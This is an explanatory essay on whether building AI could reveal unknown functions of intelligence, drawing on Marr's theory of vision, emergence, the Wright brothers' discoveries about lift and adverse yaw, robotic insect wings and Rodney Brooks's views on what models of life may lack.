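# Could building artificial intelligence reveal functions of intelligence that we do not yet know?

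## What would it mean for building a machine to reveal a function of intelligence?

Artificial intelligence is the attempt to build machines that do what people and animals do with their minds, such as seeing, remembering, planning and talking. Some researchers suspect that intelligence depends on something nobody has yet identified, and that engineers will discover it only by building machines and finding out what they can and cannot do. The usual comparison is with flight, because aircraft flew before physicists agreed on how lift works.

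Seeing is an everyday example. Someone who looks at a grey cup on a grey table sees at once where the cup stops, and would hardly guess that this needed explaining. David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1970s, recalled that in the 1960s almost nobody realised how hard this would be for a machine. Programmers tried to find the outlines of objects by looking for places where the brightness of an image changes. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) reports that the most important outlines often showed no such change, textured surfaces produced many false ones, and even a clear edge was likely to fade out after a short distance. People had been solving this problem all their lives without knowing it existed. Marr was relying on his memory of what his colleagues expected, not a survey, but Edelman (2012), reassessing his work thirty years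 later, agreed that the ease of seeing hides the difficulty of explaining it.

### Function, mechanism and theory

A *function* is something a system does that contributes to its performance, such as remembering or steering. A *mechanism* is the set of parts and steps that carry out the function. Philosophers also use "mechanism" more broadly. The minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) covers any parts whose organised activities are responsible for a phenomenon, so the greenhouse effect has a mechanism even though it serves no purpose. The narrower sense is more useful for intelligence because the same function can have several mechanisms.

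Following one voice in a crowded room illustrates the difference between finding a mechanism that does a job and learning how people do it. In experiments at MIT in the early 1950s, Cherry asked how listeners do this and on what logical basis one could design a machine to do the same. Listeners do it remarkably well, and McDermott (2010) describes a mixture of eight speakers in which people can still make out part of what the target speaker is saying. Arons (1992) later asked whether a machine should use the same cues as people or other acoustic evidence that human hearing exploits poorly. An engineer who succeeded with the other evidence would have found a mechanism that does the job, but would have learned rather little about human hearing.

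A *theory* explains why a mechanism achieves its function. Neither good predictions nor a working machine amounts to a theory. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a falling barometer lets people predict a storm but doesn't explain it. Marr complained that artificial intelligence researchers had for far too long treated a program that did some task as a theory of that task, even though running the program was often the only way to learn whether it could handle a new case.

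His remedy was to separate three levels at which one can understand any machine that processes information, and he introduced them with a supermarket cash register. At the level of *computational theory* one asks what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The register adds. Marr derived this from what shoppers would think fair: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, nor should splitting them into two piles and paying for each, and buying an item and then returning it should leave nothing to pay. These rules, he wrote, define addition. (Strictly, they also fit clock arithmetic, in which 9 and 4 make 1, so he was relying on some further rule too obvious to state.)

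The level of *representation and algorithm* concerns how the device represents numbers and what procedure it uses to combine them. For example, it might use decimal digits, adding them from the right and carrying whenever a column exceeds 9. Roman numerals could represent the same prices but would make multiplication much harder. The level of *hardware* concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the transistors in the register, and two programmers once built an unbeatable noughts-and-crosses player out of a children's construction set.

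Marr thought computational theory was the most important of these levels and the most neglected. He had started with neurons. In 1969 he proposed that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, is a large and simple memory for learning movements. He was disappointed that the theory, even if correct, did not help him work out how to program a mechanical arm. He concluded that trying to understand perception from neurons alone is like trying to understand bird flight from feathers alone, because feathers and wing shapes make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

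In *Aerodynamics For Cognition*, the psychologist Tom Griffiths uses the same comparison in a way more favorable to studying living things. A bird and a jet both have to stay in the air, so an engineer can learn aerodynamics from a bird's wing, and Griffiths studies people in the hope of finding the equivalent principles for thought. Neither man's remark is evidence that such principles exist and are still unknown, and it is an open question whether intelligence has any as compact as those of aerodynamics.

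### What can be unknown before the machine exists

Before building a machine, people may be unable to explain a familiar function, or may have overlooked something it requires. They may also be unable to predict what their own design will do, or may never have encountered the function. Showing that the machine revealed something requires different evidence in each case.

In a *late explanation*, people already know of a function but explain it only after machines perform it. Lift is the standard example. To establish a case, one must show that a working machine came before an accepted theory. That order alone is weak evidence that the machine led to the theory, which might have come from unrelated mathematics. A measurement on the machine that decided between rival explanations would be better evidence. If a sound theory had already been published but the builders had not read it, the explanation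 came before the machine and was neglected.

In a *late discovery*, people first notice a requirement when a machine fails to meet it, although natural minds had always met it. Marr's outlines are one example. Another, from aviation, is adverse yaw, the swing of an aircraft's nose away from the intended turn. The evidence should include a failure, a diagnosis, and a repaired machine that works because it now meets the requirement. Researchers should also check that people or animals do meet it, and that no physiologist or philosopher had already described it under another name.

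The harder job is to tell a requirement of the task from a quirk of one design. Marr's distinction between computational theory, algorithm and hardware helps with this. In the closing dialogue of *Vision* (1982), Marr compared a formula for the first filtering of an image, a slice of retina that he believed carries out roughly that filtering, and a silicon chip built to do it. He argued that the task alone determines the computational theory, whereas the algorithm also depends on the hardware. So a requirement that comes from the task applies to every design, while one that comes from the algorithm or the hardware may disappear in a different design.

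One supposed requirement from computer vision failed this kind of check. By the early 1970s many in the field believed that recognising objects was so hard that a program would need every possible kind of information. A 1976 program identified a telephone partly from the knowledge that telephones are black and sit on desks. But in October 1973 Marr had heard the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington describe patients with damage to the left parietal lobe. Many could not name an object or say what it was for, yet they could convey that they saw its shape correctly, even from an unusual angle. Marr inferred that vision can deliver the shape of a thing without knowledge of what the thing is. At least for perceiving shape, then, the need for knowledge about offices was specific to those programs.

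An *unplanned ability* is one that a trained system acquires although nobody designed it in or trained for it directly. For example, language models are programs trained to predict the next piece of text, but they turned out to be able to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, the text a user gives them. The best evidence that an ability was unplanned is the developers' records of their aims and training data, together with tests on tasks absent from those data. Users' surprise is much weaker evidence, because the developers may have trained for the ability, or the data may contain thousands of near-copies of the test. If the ability disappears in a model built differently, or when the test is scored another way, it is probably specific to that model or test.

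A *new function* is something engineered systems do that no natural mind does. For example, engineers can copy everything one machine has learned into another in a single operation, and no animal can transfer its memories that way. Doing a familiar thing faster does not qualify, and the comparison has to include other animals as well as humans. Marr noted that philosophers since Aristotle had discussed why a straight stick looks bent in water, but that none of them, as far as he knew, had considered the heron. Herons strike at fish they see from above the surface, and may well correct for the bending of light. An inventor who compared a machine only with people could easily mistake its ability to make this correction for a new function.

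### How engineers train a neural network

Unplanned abilities are possible because of how engineers now make most of these systems. A *neural network* is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength of its connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed rule to the sum, and passes on the number this produces. The connection strengths, with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's *parameters*. Large networks have billions of them.

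Nobody sets these by hand. Training usually starts from random values. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output falls from the desired one, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (slope of the error with respect to *w*)

Here *w* is a parameter and *η* is a small step size. For example, a network with a single connection of strength 0.5 turns an input of 2 into an output of 1. If the desired output is 3 and the error is the square of the difference, the error is 4 and its slope with respect to the connection's strength is −8. With a step size of 0.05, the strength rises to 0.9, the output becomes 1.8, and the error falls to 1.44. Training a large network adjusts all its parameters at once in this way, repeatedly, over an enormous number of examples.

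A *language model* is a neural network trained on text in this way. Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The network reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training corrects the network using the token that actually came next. To write, the model produces a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers often train the model further to follow instructions or solve problems, a stage called *post-training*. Efforts to improve models increasingly focus on post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

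*Scaling* means improving a system by enlarging its network, training data or computation while leaving the design largely unchanged. It is relevant to the suspicion that some idea is missing, because if a larger version of an old design gains an ability that the smaller one lacked, its makers needed no new principle to produce that ability, though they may need one to explain it.

In Marr's terms, training a model is an odd way to build something, because the engineers know the hardware and choose the training goal, but nobody writes the algorithm. The algorithm is spread over billions of parameters, and anyone who wants to understand it has to work it out afterwards.

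### Weak and strong emergence

People often call the surprises that result *emergent*. Behaviour is emergent when it appears in a whole system, or at a larger scale, but was not evident in the parts or at smaller scales. Philosophers use the word for two very different claims. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, and strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from truths about the parts.

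The standard example of the weak kind is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells governed by one rule. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of them are. Nothing in the rule refers to movement, yet one pattern of five cells, the glider, travels one square diagonally every four steps. The rule and the starting position fully determine this movement, though most people would not expect it.

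Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gave a stricter definition: one can derive a weakly emergent state from the rules and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, which means working through the steps. He took another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, which throws out gliders and debris as it spreads, and asked whether it would grow for ever. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out was to let it run. (It settles down after 1,103 steps.)

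Under Chalmers's definition, a surprising behaviour stops being emergent once people learn to expect it. Bedau's definition does not depend on what anyone knows, because even a superhumanly fast calculator would have to go through the steps. It therefore gives the better reason to think that building a machine can reveal things. If there is no shortcut for working out a system's behaviour from its design, people have to run the system to learn what it does, however well they understand its parts. It is unsettled whether the abilities of trained networks are like this, or whether a good theory would let people predict them without running the system.

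Strong emergence would be a much larger claim. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of it, consciousness, and that connecting consciousness with physics would take new fundamental laws. He thinks the behaviour of networks of simple units can be deduced from the parts, though perhaps with great difficulty. Bedau found strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and pointed out that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, most of them then about twenty-five years old. The argument about building machines does not depend on this dispute, because it requires only weak emergence, in which people fail to foresee what follows from parts and rules they already have.

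## What did building aircraft reveal about lift and control?

Lift is the upward force that air exerts on a wing moving through it, and drag is the force that holds the wing back. People had measured both long before anyone flew an aeroplane. In 1804 George Cayley, an English landowner and engineer, fixed a small flat surface to the end of a rotating arm and measured how much weight it would support. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, measured the forces on curved surfaces shaped like birds' wings and published the results in 1889. He then built and flew gliders until a crash killed him in 1896.

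Lilienthal's death led Wilbur and Orville Wright to take up the subject of flight. Their book *The Early History of the Airplane* reprints a 1901 lecture in which Wilbur divided the remaining difficulties into wings, engines, and balancing and steering. He thought engineers had more or less solved the first two, though others have since put more weight on engine power in explaining when flight arrived. An 8,000-pound machine had already lifted itself in 1893, but it failed because its operators could not balance or steer it. Aeroplane builders were therefore not searching for an unknown ingredient to produce lift, although they still lacked an explanation of lift that physicists accepted.

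### Calculating lift without explaining it

The Wrights chose the size of their wings with a formula that NASA, the American space agency, gives in its history of their work:

*L* = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*<sub>L</sub>

*L* is the lift in pounds, *S* the wing's area in square feet and *V* the speed of the air in miles per hour. The Smeaton coefficient, *k*, is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot that faces a wind of one mile per hour. The lift coefficient, *C*<sub>L</sub>, is the wing's lift as a fraction of the force on a flat plate of the same area facing the same wind. It depends on the wing's shape and the angle at which the wing meets the air.

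For a wing of 300 square feet with a lift coefficient of 0.5, in a wind of 20 miles per hour, the traditional value of *k*, 0.005, gives a calculated lift of 300 pounds. With 0.0033, the value the Wrights later settled on, the calculated lift is 198 pounds. Their 1901 glider and its pilot together weighed 240 pounds, so a designer who trusted the traditional value would wrongly expect this wing to lift them off the ground.

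An engineer can use such a formula without knowing why moving air pushes a wing upwards, much as developers of language models choose the size of a network using scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past results. However, the force on the plate depends on air density, so, as NASA points out, any one value of *k* is right at only one altitude. The early Wright machines never climbed high enough for this to matter.

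The Wright brothers calculated that their 1901 glider, with 308 square feet of wing, would carry a man in a wind of 17 miles per hour at an angle of three degrees. At that angle it could not support even its own 100 pounds. Wilbur put the lift at scarcely one third of the calculated amount. He suspected that their wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, that the Smeaton coefficient was at least 20 per cent too high, that Lilienthal's lift coefficient at three degrees was nearly 50 per cent too high, and that two wings, one above the other, lifted less than they would separately. The first three errors alone would reduce the lift to about 40 per cent of the calculated amount.

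Published values of the coefficient ran from 0.0027 to 0.005, and the Wrights knew it, although popular accounts describe their glider as exposing a mistake that nobody had questioned. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*, for instance, states that 0.005 had been accepted as true for almost 150 years. On 26 September 1901, before the brothers had built a wind tunnel, Wright (1901) wrote in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* that Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution and officials of the Weather Bureau had both found about 0.0032. In a letter three weeks later, Wright noted that Chanute, a Chicago engineer who advised the brothers, thought the higher figure came from experiments in natural wind and the lower from still air. A good value was therefore already in print alongside several bad ones, and the disappointing glider gave the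 Wrights a reason to find out which value was right.

Wilbur first planned to test Lilienthal's table with a bicycle wheel laid on its side. On the rim he would mount a curved surface of one square foot, set at five degrees, and a flat plate of 0.66 square feet facing the wind. If the table was right, the lift on the curved surface would roughly balance the push on the plate, and the wheel would stay still. Since both surfaces met the same wind, *k* and *V*² cancelled out, leaving only the lift coefficient to be tested. Natural wind gave poor results, so the brothers fixed the wheel to the front of a bicycle and rode it through the streets of Dayton. The wheel turned because the push on the plate was stronger. An error in the Smeaton coefficient would have affected both surfaces equally, although the Commission's history lists it, along with the table, as a possible cause.

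The wheel was too crude for accurate measurement, so they built a wind tunnel, a square tube with a fan. A balance inside compared the lift of a model wing with the drag of a flat plate, again leaving out *k*. They tabulated nearly 50 shapes at angles from zero to 45 degrees. They found that the wind put more force on a square plate at 30 degrees than at 45, which seemed so odd that they almost doubted the apparatus. To check, they made a weather vane from two plates set 80 degrees apart. If the result was right, the vane could not point steadily into the wind, because any small turn would put more force on the plate at the smaller angle and push the vane further round. The vane swung aside as they had calculated.

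By the middle of December, the Wrights were surprised to find that Lilienthal's table was largely correct for the wing he had measured. They had mistakenly applied it to wings with different curves and proportions. NASA's *Unpowered Aircraft (1900 -1902)* traces the better value of *k* to the brothers' flight tests, so they needed the gliders to correct *k* and the wind tunnel to correct the other numbers. Their next glider had about the same wing area as the old one, but its wings were much longer and narrower, 32 feet by 5 instead of 22 by 7. Its lift came very close to the calculated value.

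With propellers, by contrast, the Wrights worked out the theory before they built the part. They expected to borrow a theory from marine engineers, but after a century of propellers on ships, the engineers had only rules of thumb. The brothers could not run a long series of trials, so they argued for several months until they understood how a propeller works, then designed one entirely by calculation. It turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had achieved.

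### Why the gliders turned the wrong way

In his 1901 lecture, Wilbur Wright said that birds had learned to balance so thoroughly that people watching them could not see the skill: "We only learn to appreciate it when we try to imitate it." Earlier designers had hung the weight far below the wings, which made the machine swing like a pendulum, or had set the wings in a shallow V, which kept it level in calm air but upset it in gusts. The Wrights wanted the pilot to balance the aircraft, so they built wings that he could twist, or *warp*, so that one side met the air at a greater angle than the other and produced more lift. This worked well when they flew the machine as a kite in 1900.

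In free flight in 1901, wing warping sometimes turned the glider the wrong way. To turn right, the pilot warped the wings so that the left wing met the air at a greater angle. The left wing then produced more lift and rose, and the glider began to bank to the right as intended. But the greater angle also increased the drag on the left wing, which slowed it and swung the nose to the left. This effect is called adverse yaw, where *yaw* means side-to-side movement of the nose.

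The difference in drag also changes each wing's lift, because lift depends on the square of speed. If warping raises the left wing's lift coefficient by 10 per cent but drag slows that wing by 5 per cent, its lift becomes 1.10 × 0.95², or about 0.99 of what it was. On the right, a coefficient 10 per cent lower and a speed 5 per cent higher give almost the same result, so the warping has lost its effect. If the left wing slows a little more, it drops. In a later US patent, *Flying-machine*, the Wright brothers described this gain in lift on the faster side. The problem had not appeared when they flew the machine as a kite, probably because the cords kept one side from falling behind the other.

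Wilbur wrote at the time that this was "a very unlooked for result" and that it upset their theories of turning. A century later, Kochersberger, Ash and colleagues (2002), in *An Evaluation of the Wright 1901 Glider Using Full Scale Wind Tunnel*, measured the forces on a full-size reproduction of the glider in a wind tunnel at NASA's Langley Research Center. They used the measurements to simulate a pilot warping the wings for a right turn. The simulated glider started to the right, swung left, and settled into a steady left turn. Adverse yaw contributed to this, as did the glider's tendency to roll whenever it slipped sideways. The direction of the effect agrees with what the brothers saw, but its size is less certain because the instruments could not measure one of the yawing forces accurately.

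The Wrights added two fixed upright fins behind the wings of their 1902 glider to keep the nose straight. The fins helped at first, but once the glider began to slide towards its lower wing, air struck them from that side and turned the nose further that way. This slowed the lower wing, which lost lift and sank more. Warping the wings to raise it only added drag on that side. The glider spiralled into the sand, which the brothers called "well-digging", according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Success! Orville’s and Wilbur’s 1902 Glider Flights*.

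Orville proposed making the tail movable, so that the pilot could adjust it during a turn. Wilbur thought the pilot already had enough to do, and suggested connecting it to the wires that warped the wings. On 6 October 1902 they replaced the fins with a single movable rudder, and they made nearly 1,000 glides that autumn. In *Flying-Machine* (Wright and Wright, 1906), the patent they applied for the following March, they explained that the rudder always turned towards the side with less drag and held that side back, so that the two wings kept pace with each other. The rudder did not fully solve the problem. Whatever the pilot did, their powered machines of 1904 and 1905 sometimes rolled over while circling, and the brothers did not fully overcome this until the end of September 1905.

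Adverse yaw also occurs without wing warping, because any aircraft that banks by increasing lift on one side will usually have more drag on that side. The hinged flaps, or *ailerons*, that later replaced warping therefore cause the same problem. A rudder is only one way to deal with it, since birds turn well without an upright fin.

Another surprise of 1901 was specific to one wing design. Books taught that the point where lift acts moves forward as a wing's angle to the wind decreases. On the Wrights' deeply curved wing, it moved backward at small angles, which tended to pitch the glider into the ground. The Wrights used wires to pull the wings into a flatter curve, and the glider again responded promptly to its controls.

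Someone may have described adverse yaw before the Wrights encountered it. The Englishman Matthew Boulton patented something like ailerons in 1868, but the idea was soon forgotten. Charles Renard, Alphonse Pénaud and Louis Mouillard later described or built movable surfaces on the rear edges of wings. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Oldies and Oddities*, the historian Charles Gibbs-Smith thought these were air brakes, meant to turn the craft by increasing the drag on one wing. If he was right, inventors already knew that uneven drag swings the nose, and had used it. That knowledge would have put them much closer to discovering adverse yaw than the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Modifying the machine* suggests, since it credits the Wrights with accidentally discovering yaw itself as a third direction of control.

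The Wrights seem to have been the first to notice that banking a glider produces unwanted uneven drag. Kochersberger and colleagues state that nobody had identified the effect before the 1901 flights, but theirs is an engineering study, not a search of the historical record. When the Wrights sued the French pilot Louis Paulhan over their patent, his lawyers had a motive to make such a search. Hand (1910) records in *Wright Co. v. Paulhan* that the defence argued that combining a rudder with wings set at different angles was not new. However, that argument concerned the device, and someone could have built the combination without understanding why it was necessary.

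### How physicists came to agree about lift

By the First World War the aeroplane was plainly a success, and experts in Britain and Germany still held different theories of how its wings worked. The theory that eventually won depends on an idea called *circulation*. Air moves faster over the top of a lifting wing than underneath it. One can treat this flow as a steady stream past the wing plus a second flow round it, backwards over the top and forwards below. No actual air goes all the way round, because the stream carries it off. To measure the circulation, one follows a closed loop around the wing, multiplies each short step by the speed of the air along it, and adds up the results. The lift then follows from a short formula:

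lift per unit span = air density × speed × circulation

*Span* is the length of the wing from tip to tip. The formula gives the lift only if the circulation is known, and in an imaginary fluid without friction any amount of circulation is possible, including none. Requiring the air to leave the wing's sharp rear edge smoothly, instead of whipping round it, fixes the amount. For a long, thin, flat plate, the circulation is then π × width × speed × the sine of the angle to the wind. If the plate is one metre wide and set at five degrees to air moving at 10 metres per second, the circulation is about 2.7 square metres per second. With an air density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, each metre of span produces about 33 newtons of lift, enough to hold up a little over three kilograms.

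Several people reached parts of this theory independently. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, developed a version in the 1890s and published it in a book in 1907. Wilhelm Kutta, a German mathematician, published a calculation in 1902 for a curved plate like Lilienthal's, and Nikolai Joukowski in Moscow gave the general formula in 1906. Ludwig Prandtl and his colleagues at Göttingen then extended the theory to wings of limited length. Kutta's paper appeared the year before the Wrights' first powered flight in December 1903, which weakens the claim that aeroplanes flew before anyone could explain them. Gliders are a better example of flight coming before explanation. Lilienthal had found by measurement that a curved wing lifts even when it lies level with the wind, and Kutta wanted to explain why. Wright confirmed in October 1901 that such wings lift even when tilted slightly downwards.

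British mathematicians preferred a theory based on the work of Lord Rayleigh, a leading physicist of the period. In this theory, the air separates from the wing at its front and rear edges and leaves a wake of slow air behind the wing. Rayleigh had worked out the force on a tilted plate in such a flow. For the plate above, his formula gives only about 8 newtons per metre, roughly a quarter of the lift in the circulation theory.

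The sociologist David Bloor investigated why the British kept to their theory for so long. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Rival Theories of Aerofoil, 1904–26*, a summary of his project, the British knew about the German work but found it unattractive and unhelpful, and did not accept that it was better until around 1926. Bloor looked for the reason in the two groups' training. Most of the British experts were mathematical physicists from Cambridge, while the Germans were mathematically skilled engineers from technical colleges. He recognised that blaming a difference in culture comes close to restating the problem, so he studied what each group's institutions expected and rewarded.

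The British also had a scientific reason to doubt the theory. It attributed lift to circulation in a frictionless fluid, but circulation can never arise in such a fluid if it starts at rest. In real air, friction starts the circulation. An engineer who wanted a good value for lift could accept this gap in the theory more easily than a physicist who wanted to know where the lift came from.

Aircraft did little to settle the dispute. They flew regardless of which theory their designers believed, and the Germans tested circulation theory mainly on model wings in wind tunnels. Successful flight gave people a practical reason to care about the answer, but the British still did not accept circulation theory for more than twenty years after Kutta's paper.

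### Mechanical insects

Insect flight was a further puzzle. Theories developed for steadily moving wings gave too little lift for many insects to hover, so there had to be some extra source of lift, and biologists had proposed several. A real wing is too small and beats too fast for the air around it to be followed easily. Engineers can instead study a larger, slower model. The air flows in the same pattern if the model's size and speed and the fluid's viscosity are in the right proportion. In air, a model wing ten times as long must move at a tenth of the speed. Each stroke is also ten times as long, so the wing beats a hundred times more slowly.

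Ellington, van den Berg and colleagues (1996), in *Leading-edge Vortices in Insect Flight*, studied hawkmoth flight with a mechanical "flapper" about ten times the size of the moth. A hawkmoth beats its wings about 25 times a second, but the flapper took three or four seconds over each beat. Smoke in the air around it formed a strong whirl, or *vortex*, along the front edge of the wing on the downstroke. The low pressure inside such a vortex adds lift. On an ordinary wing tilted too steeply, the vortex soon drifts away and the lift collapses, which pilots call a stall. On the flapper, air flowed along the wing towards the tip and held the vortex in place.

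The team also saw the vortex in smoke around real moths, so they did not have to assume that the animal worked like the model. The vortex was strong enough to account for the missing lift in the downstroke. It formed because the sweeping wing was held at a steep angle, which counted against rival proposals that the extra lift came from the wing's rotation. Engineers already knew of a similar vortex on the triangular wings of some fast aircraft, and the flapper helped show that a moth uses one too.

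For *Wing Rotation and the Aerodynamic Basis of Insect Flight*, Dickinson, Lehmann and Sane (1999) built a large model of a fruit fly's wings, moved it slowly through a tank of mineral oil and measured the force on a wing throughout the stroke. They found that the stall vortex produced force during the sweep, and that there were extra bursts of force at each end, where the wing flips over and reverses. Flipping the wing just before the reversal added lift, while flipping it late pushed the wing down. When they stopped the wing immediately after it had reversed, there was still a force on it for a moment, because the fluid stirred up by the previous stroke was still moving against it.

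Rotation did contribute to lift, at least in the fly, along with the vortex and the reused wake. A researcher cannot make a live fly delay the flip while keeping everything else the same, but the robot made that comparison possible. The researchers built the robot to study an animal that already flew, and the robot itself did not fly.

### How the cases fit the four kinds of discovery

Lift is an example of late explanation, though a less clear one than the usual comparison between AI and flight suggests. Gliders flew before anyone had a sound theory of lift, but Kutta published the core of one before the first powered aeroplane flew, and much of the later delay was in persuading people. Insect flight is a better example, because researchers used measurements on machines to decide between rival explanations of something animals had always done. The Smeaton coefficient fits none of the four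 kinds, because a good value had already been published.

Adverse yaw is the closest match to a late discovery. Birds had always dealt with it, the Wrights noticed it when their glider turned the wrong way, and the glider flew properly once they added a part to counter it. The discovery was modest, though, since they found the remedy in about fourteen months and needed no new physics. Anyone who knew that the wing producing more lift also has more drag could have worked out the problem on paper, but nobody seems to have had a reason to until there was a glider to steer.

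These cases include no unplanned abilities, because nobody trained the aircraft. They also include no new functions. The propeller, which no bird has, is a new mechanism for the old function of pushing a flyer forwards.

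## Why might models of intelligence lack something nobody has yet thought of?

The Wright brothers knew their glider lacked something because they could see it turn the wrong way. Models of living things and minds also perform worse than the originals, but it is much harder to say what they lack. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, thought it might be something nobody had yet imagined. In *The relationship between matter and life* (2001), he pointed out that physicists can put a few numbers into a program and accurately predict how fluids, planets or nuclear explosions behave, whereas models of living things never work as well as the living things do.

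Brooks meant both artificial intelligence and *artificial life*, the attempt to build systems that grow, reproduce and evolve. In one such system, Tom Ray's Tierra, small programs copied themselves with occasional errors. Parasites that nobody had written soon evolved. They were less than half the length of the original program and relied on longer programs to copy them. Brooks thought that even systems like this fell far short of the simplest forms of life.

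### Four possible faults in a model

Brooks considered four explanations. The first was that researchers might have a few parameters wrong, by which he meant choices the designer makes, such as the size of a network. Neural networks might work better with five layers of units than with the three that were then standard, or artificial evolution might need a population of 100,000 instead of about a thousand. He thought this unlikely, because someone would probably have stumbled on a much better combination by then, theorists would have analysed it, and rapid progress would have followed.

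The models may have been too simple, meaning that researchers already had all the right ideas and components but had not put enough of them together in one model. Brooks accepted that this was possible but doubted it was true of so many different aspects of biology at once.

Perhaps models of intelligence fell short because computers were too slow. Brooks gave no argument against this explanation, and his own example of computer chess supports it. A chess program of 1965 could examine a few thousand moves per second. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million per second using essentially the same ideas. Kasparov said it played as though it had a plan, but it relied entirely on a deep, fast search and had no planning stage. Brooks thought models of intelligence might improve in the same way with enough computing power.

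If any of these explanations was right, he wrote, the solution would be very useful but its details would surprise nobody. The remaining possibility was that the models lacked something fundamental that nobody had imagined. He compared this to programmers who simulate falling and colliding objects without knowing about mass. The falling looks right, because heavy and light objects fall at the same rate without air resistance, but the collisions look wrong. Suppose a 1-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 2-kilogram ball head-on, and no energy is lost. The lighter ball should bounce back at 1 metre per second and the heavier one should move off at 2. A program that treats the balls as identical would stop the first ball and send the second off at 3.

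The programmers could hide the fault by adjusting the bounce for each pair of balls, but they would have to do it again for every new pair. They might eventually notice that one number per ball was enough, and would then have discovered mass. A model's failures could lead people to a missing idea in this way, but the example depends on the failures being specific. The programmers know to look at collisions because the balls fall well but collide badly. Researchers who know only that a model is "less lifelike than an animal" have much less information about what is missing.

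### New stuff and new mathematics

Brooks described two forms the unimagined feature could take. One was *new stuff*, some ingredient of living things that science does not yet recognise, as physicists did not know of X-rays until the 1890s. The physicist Roger Penrose had proposed a weak version, in which consciousness depends on quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside nerve cells. This would require no new physics. Chalmers had suggested a stronger version, in which consciousness requires a new fundamental property of nature. Both proposals concern consciousness, so even if one is right, it may not explain why a program fails to find a cup on a table.

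The other form was *new mathematics*, a way of describing living things that requires no new physics. Researchers had already tried several fashionable candidates, including chaos theory and catastrophe theory, which deals with sudden jumps caused by gradual changes. None had improved the models as much as people hoped. Brooks suggested that existing mathematics handles some features of living matter badly. For example, a cell membrane takes its shape from forces that its molecules continually balance, and simulating this takes a great deal of computation. Programmers also have to take great care to stop simulated matter from appearing or vanishing, which real matter never does.

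To show what kind of idea might be missing, Brooks imagined a society, isolated for a century, whose scientists have never invented computers but come across a working one. They could measure its electrical signals and look for correlations, as neuroscientists do with brains, but Brooks strongly suspected that they would have to reinvent the idea of computation before they could explain what the computer was doing. He thought a good mathematician of the late nineteenth century could have learned that idea in a few days without being shocked, whereas relativity or quantum mechanics would have astonished a physicist of the same period.

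*The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor* (Brooks, 2019) describes a study in which researchers treated an old microprocessor as if it were a brain, disabling its transistors to see which video games would still run. They found 98 transistors, out of about 4,000, whose loss stopped *Donkey Kong* but not the other games. A neuroscientist might call these the *Donkey Kong* region, but no computer engineer would accept that as an explanation. The study gives some support to Brooks's view that people can measure a system in detail and still miss how it works. It provides no evidence about whether understanding the brain also requires an idea that scientists lack.

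### Is computation the wrong idea?

Brooks held this suspicion for decades. In *The Deep Question* (Brooks, 1997), an interview from four years before the *Nature* article, he asked whether all living processes share something besides computation, and admitted that the question might have no answer. He planned to keep building more complex systems and then work out what made them succeed or fail, since he did not expect to find an answer by thinking alone.

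One of his systems was Cog, a humanoid robot. A videotape showed Cog and one of its designers, Cynthia Ferrell, apparently taking turns with a whiteboard eraser, although nobody had programmed the robot to do so. Ferrell had been fitting her actions around the robot's without noticing, much as a mother does with a small child, so building the robot revealed something about people.

Brooks (2002), in *Beyond Computation*, compared researchers on living systems to astronomers before calculus, who had observations, geometry and algebra but, he said, could not really make predictions. But Johannes Kepler correctly predicted that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun in November 1631. The comparison works better for explanation, because nobody could derive the planets' paths from a law of gravity before the mathematics of Isaac Newton's time.

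Brooks never doubted that thinking has a physical mechanism. In *Computation as the Ultimate Metaphor* (2008), he explained that one can describe Pluto as computing its orbit, but Newton's laws account for it much more simply. He suspected that it is equally unhelpful to describe walking over rough ground as calculating the best place for each foot. In 2019 he gave the example of jellyfish, which have to contract all parts of their bodies together even though a nerve signal reaches some parts later than others. In some species the signal weakens as it travels, and the parts that receive a weaker signal respond more quickly. One could call this information processing, but Brooks thought ideas about synchronisation might explain it better.

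Chalmers, who was at the same meeting, replied that computation includes far more than the step-by-step kind, and that researchers could look for the right sort of computation instead of a replacement for it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik added that computational accounts predict a four-year-old's behavior better than the alternatives do. If Chalmers is right, the missing idea may be an algorithm that ordinary computers could already run. That is a much less dramatic possibility than the one Brooks (2021) raised in *Cognition without computation*, that human cognition "might have nothing whatsoever to do with computation".

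When the 2019 audience pressed him for an alternative, Brooks said he had none, then suggested a mathematics of how small pockets of order combine into larger ones. In his later *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he expects researchers to develop several kinds of network that go well beyond the simple units used in current ones, but he expects no clear winner by 2036. Brooks (2026) noted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that he had correctly expected a big new development in AI from 2023 onwards, but had no idea it would be language models.

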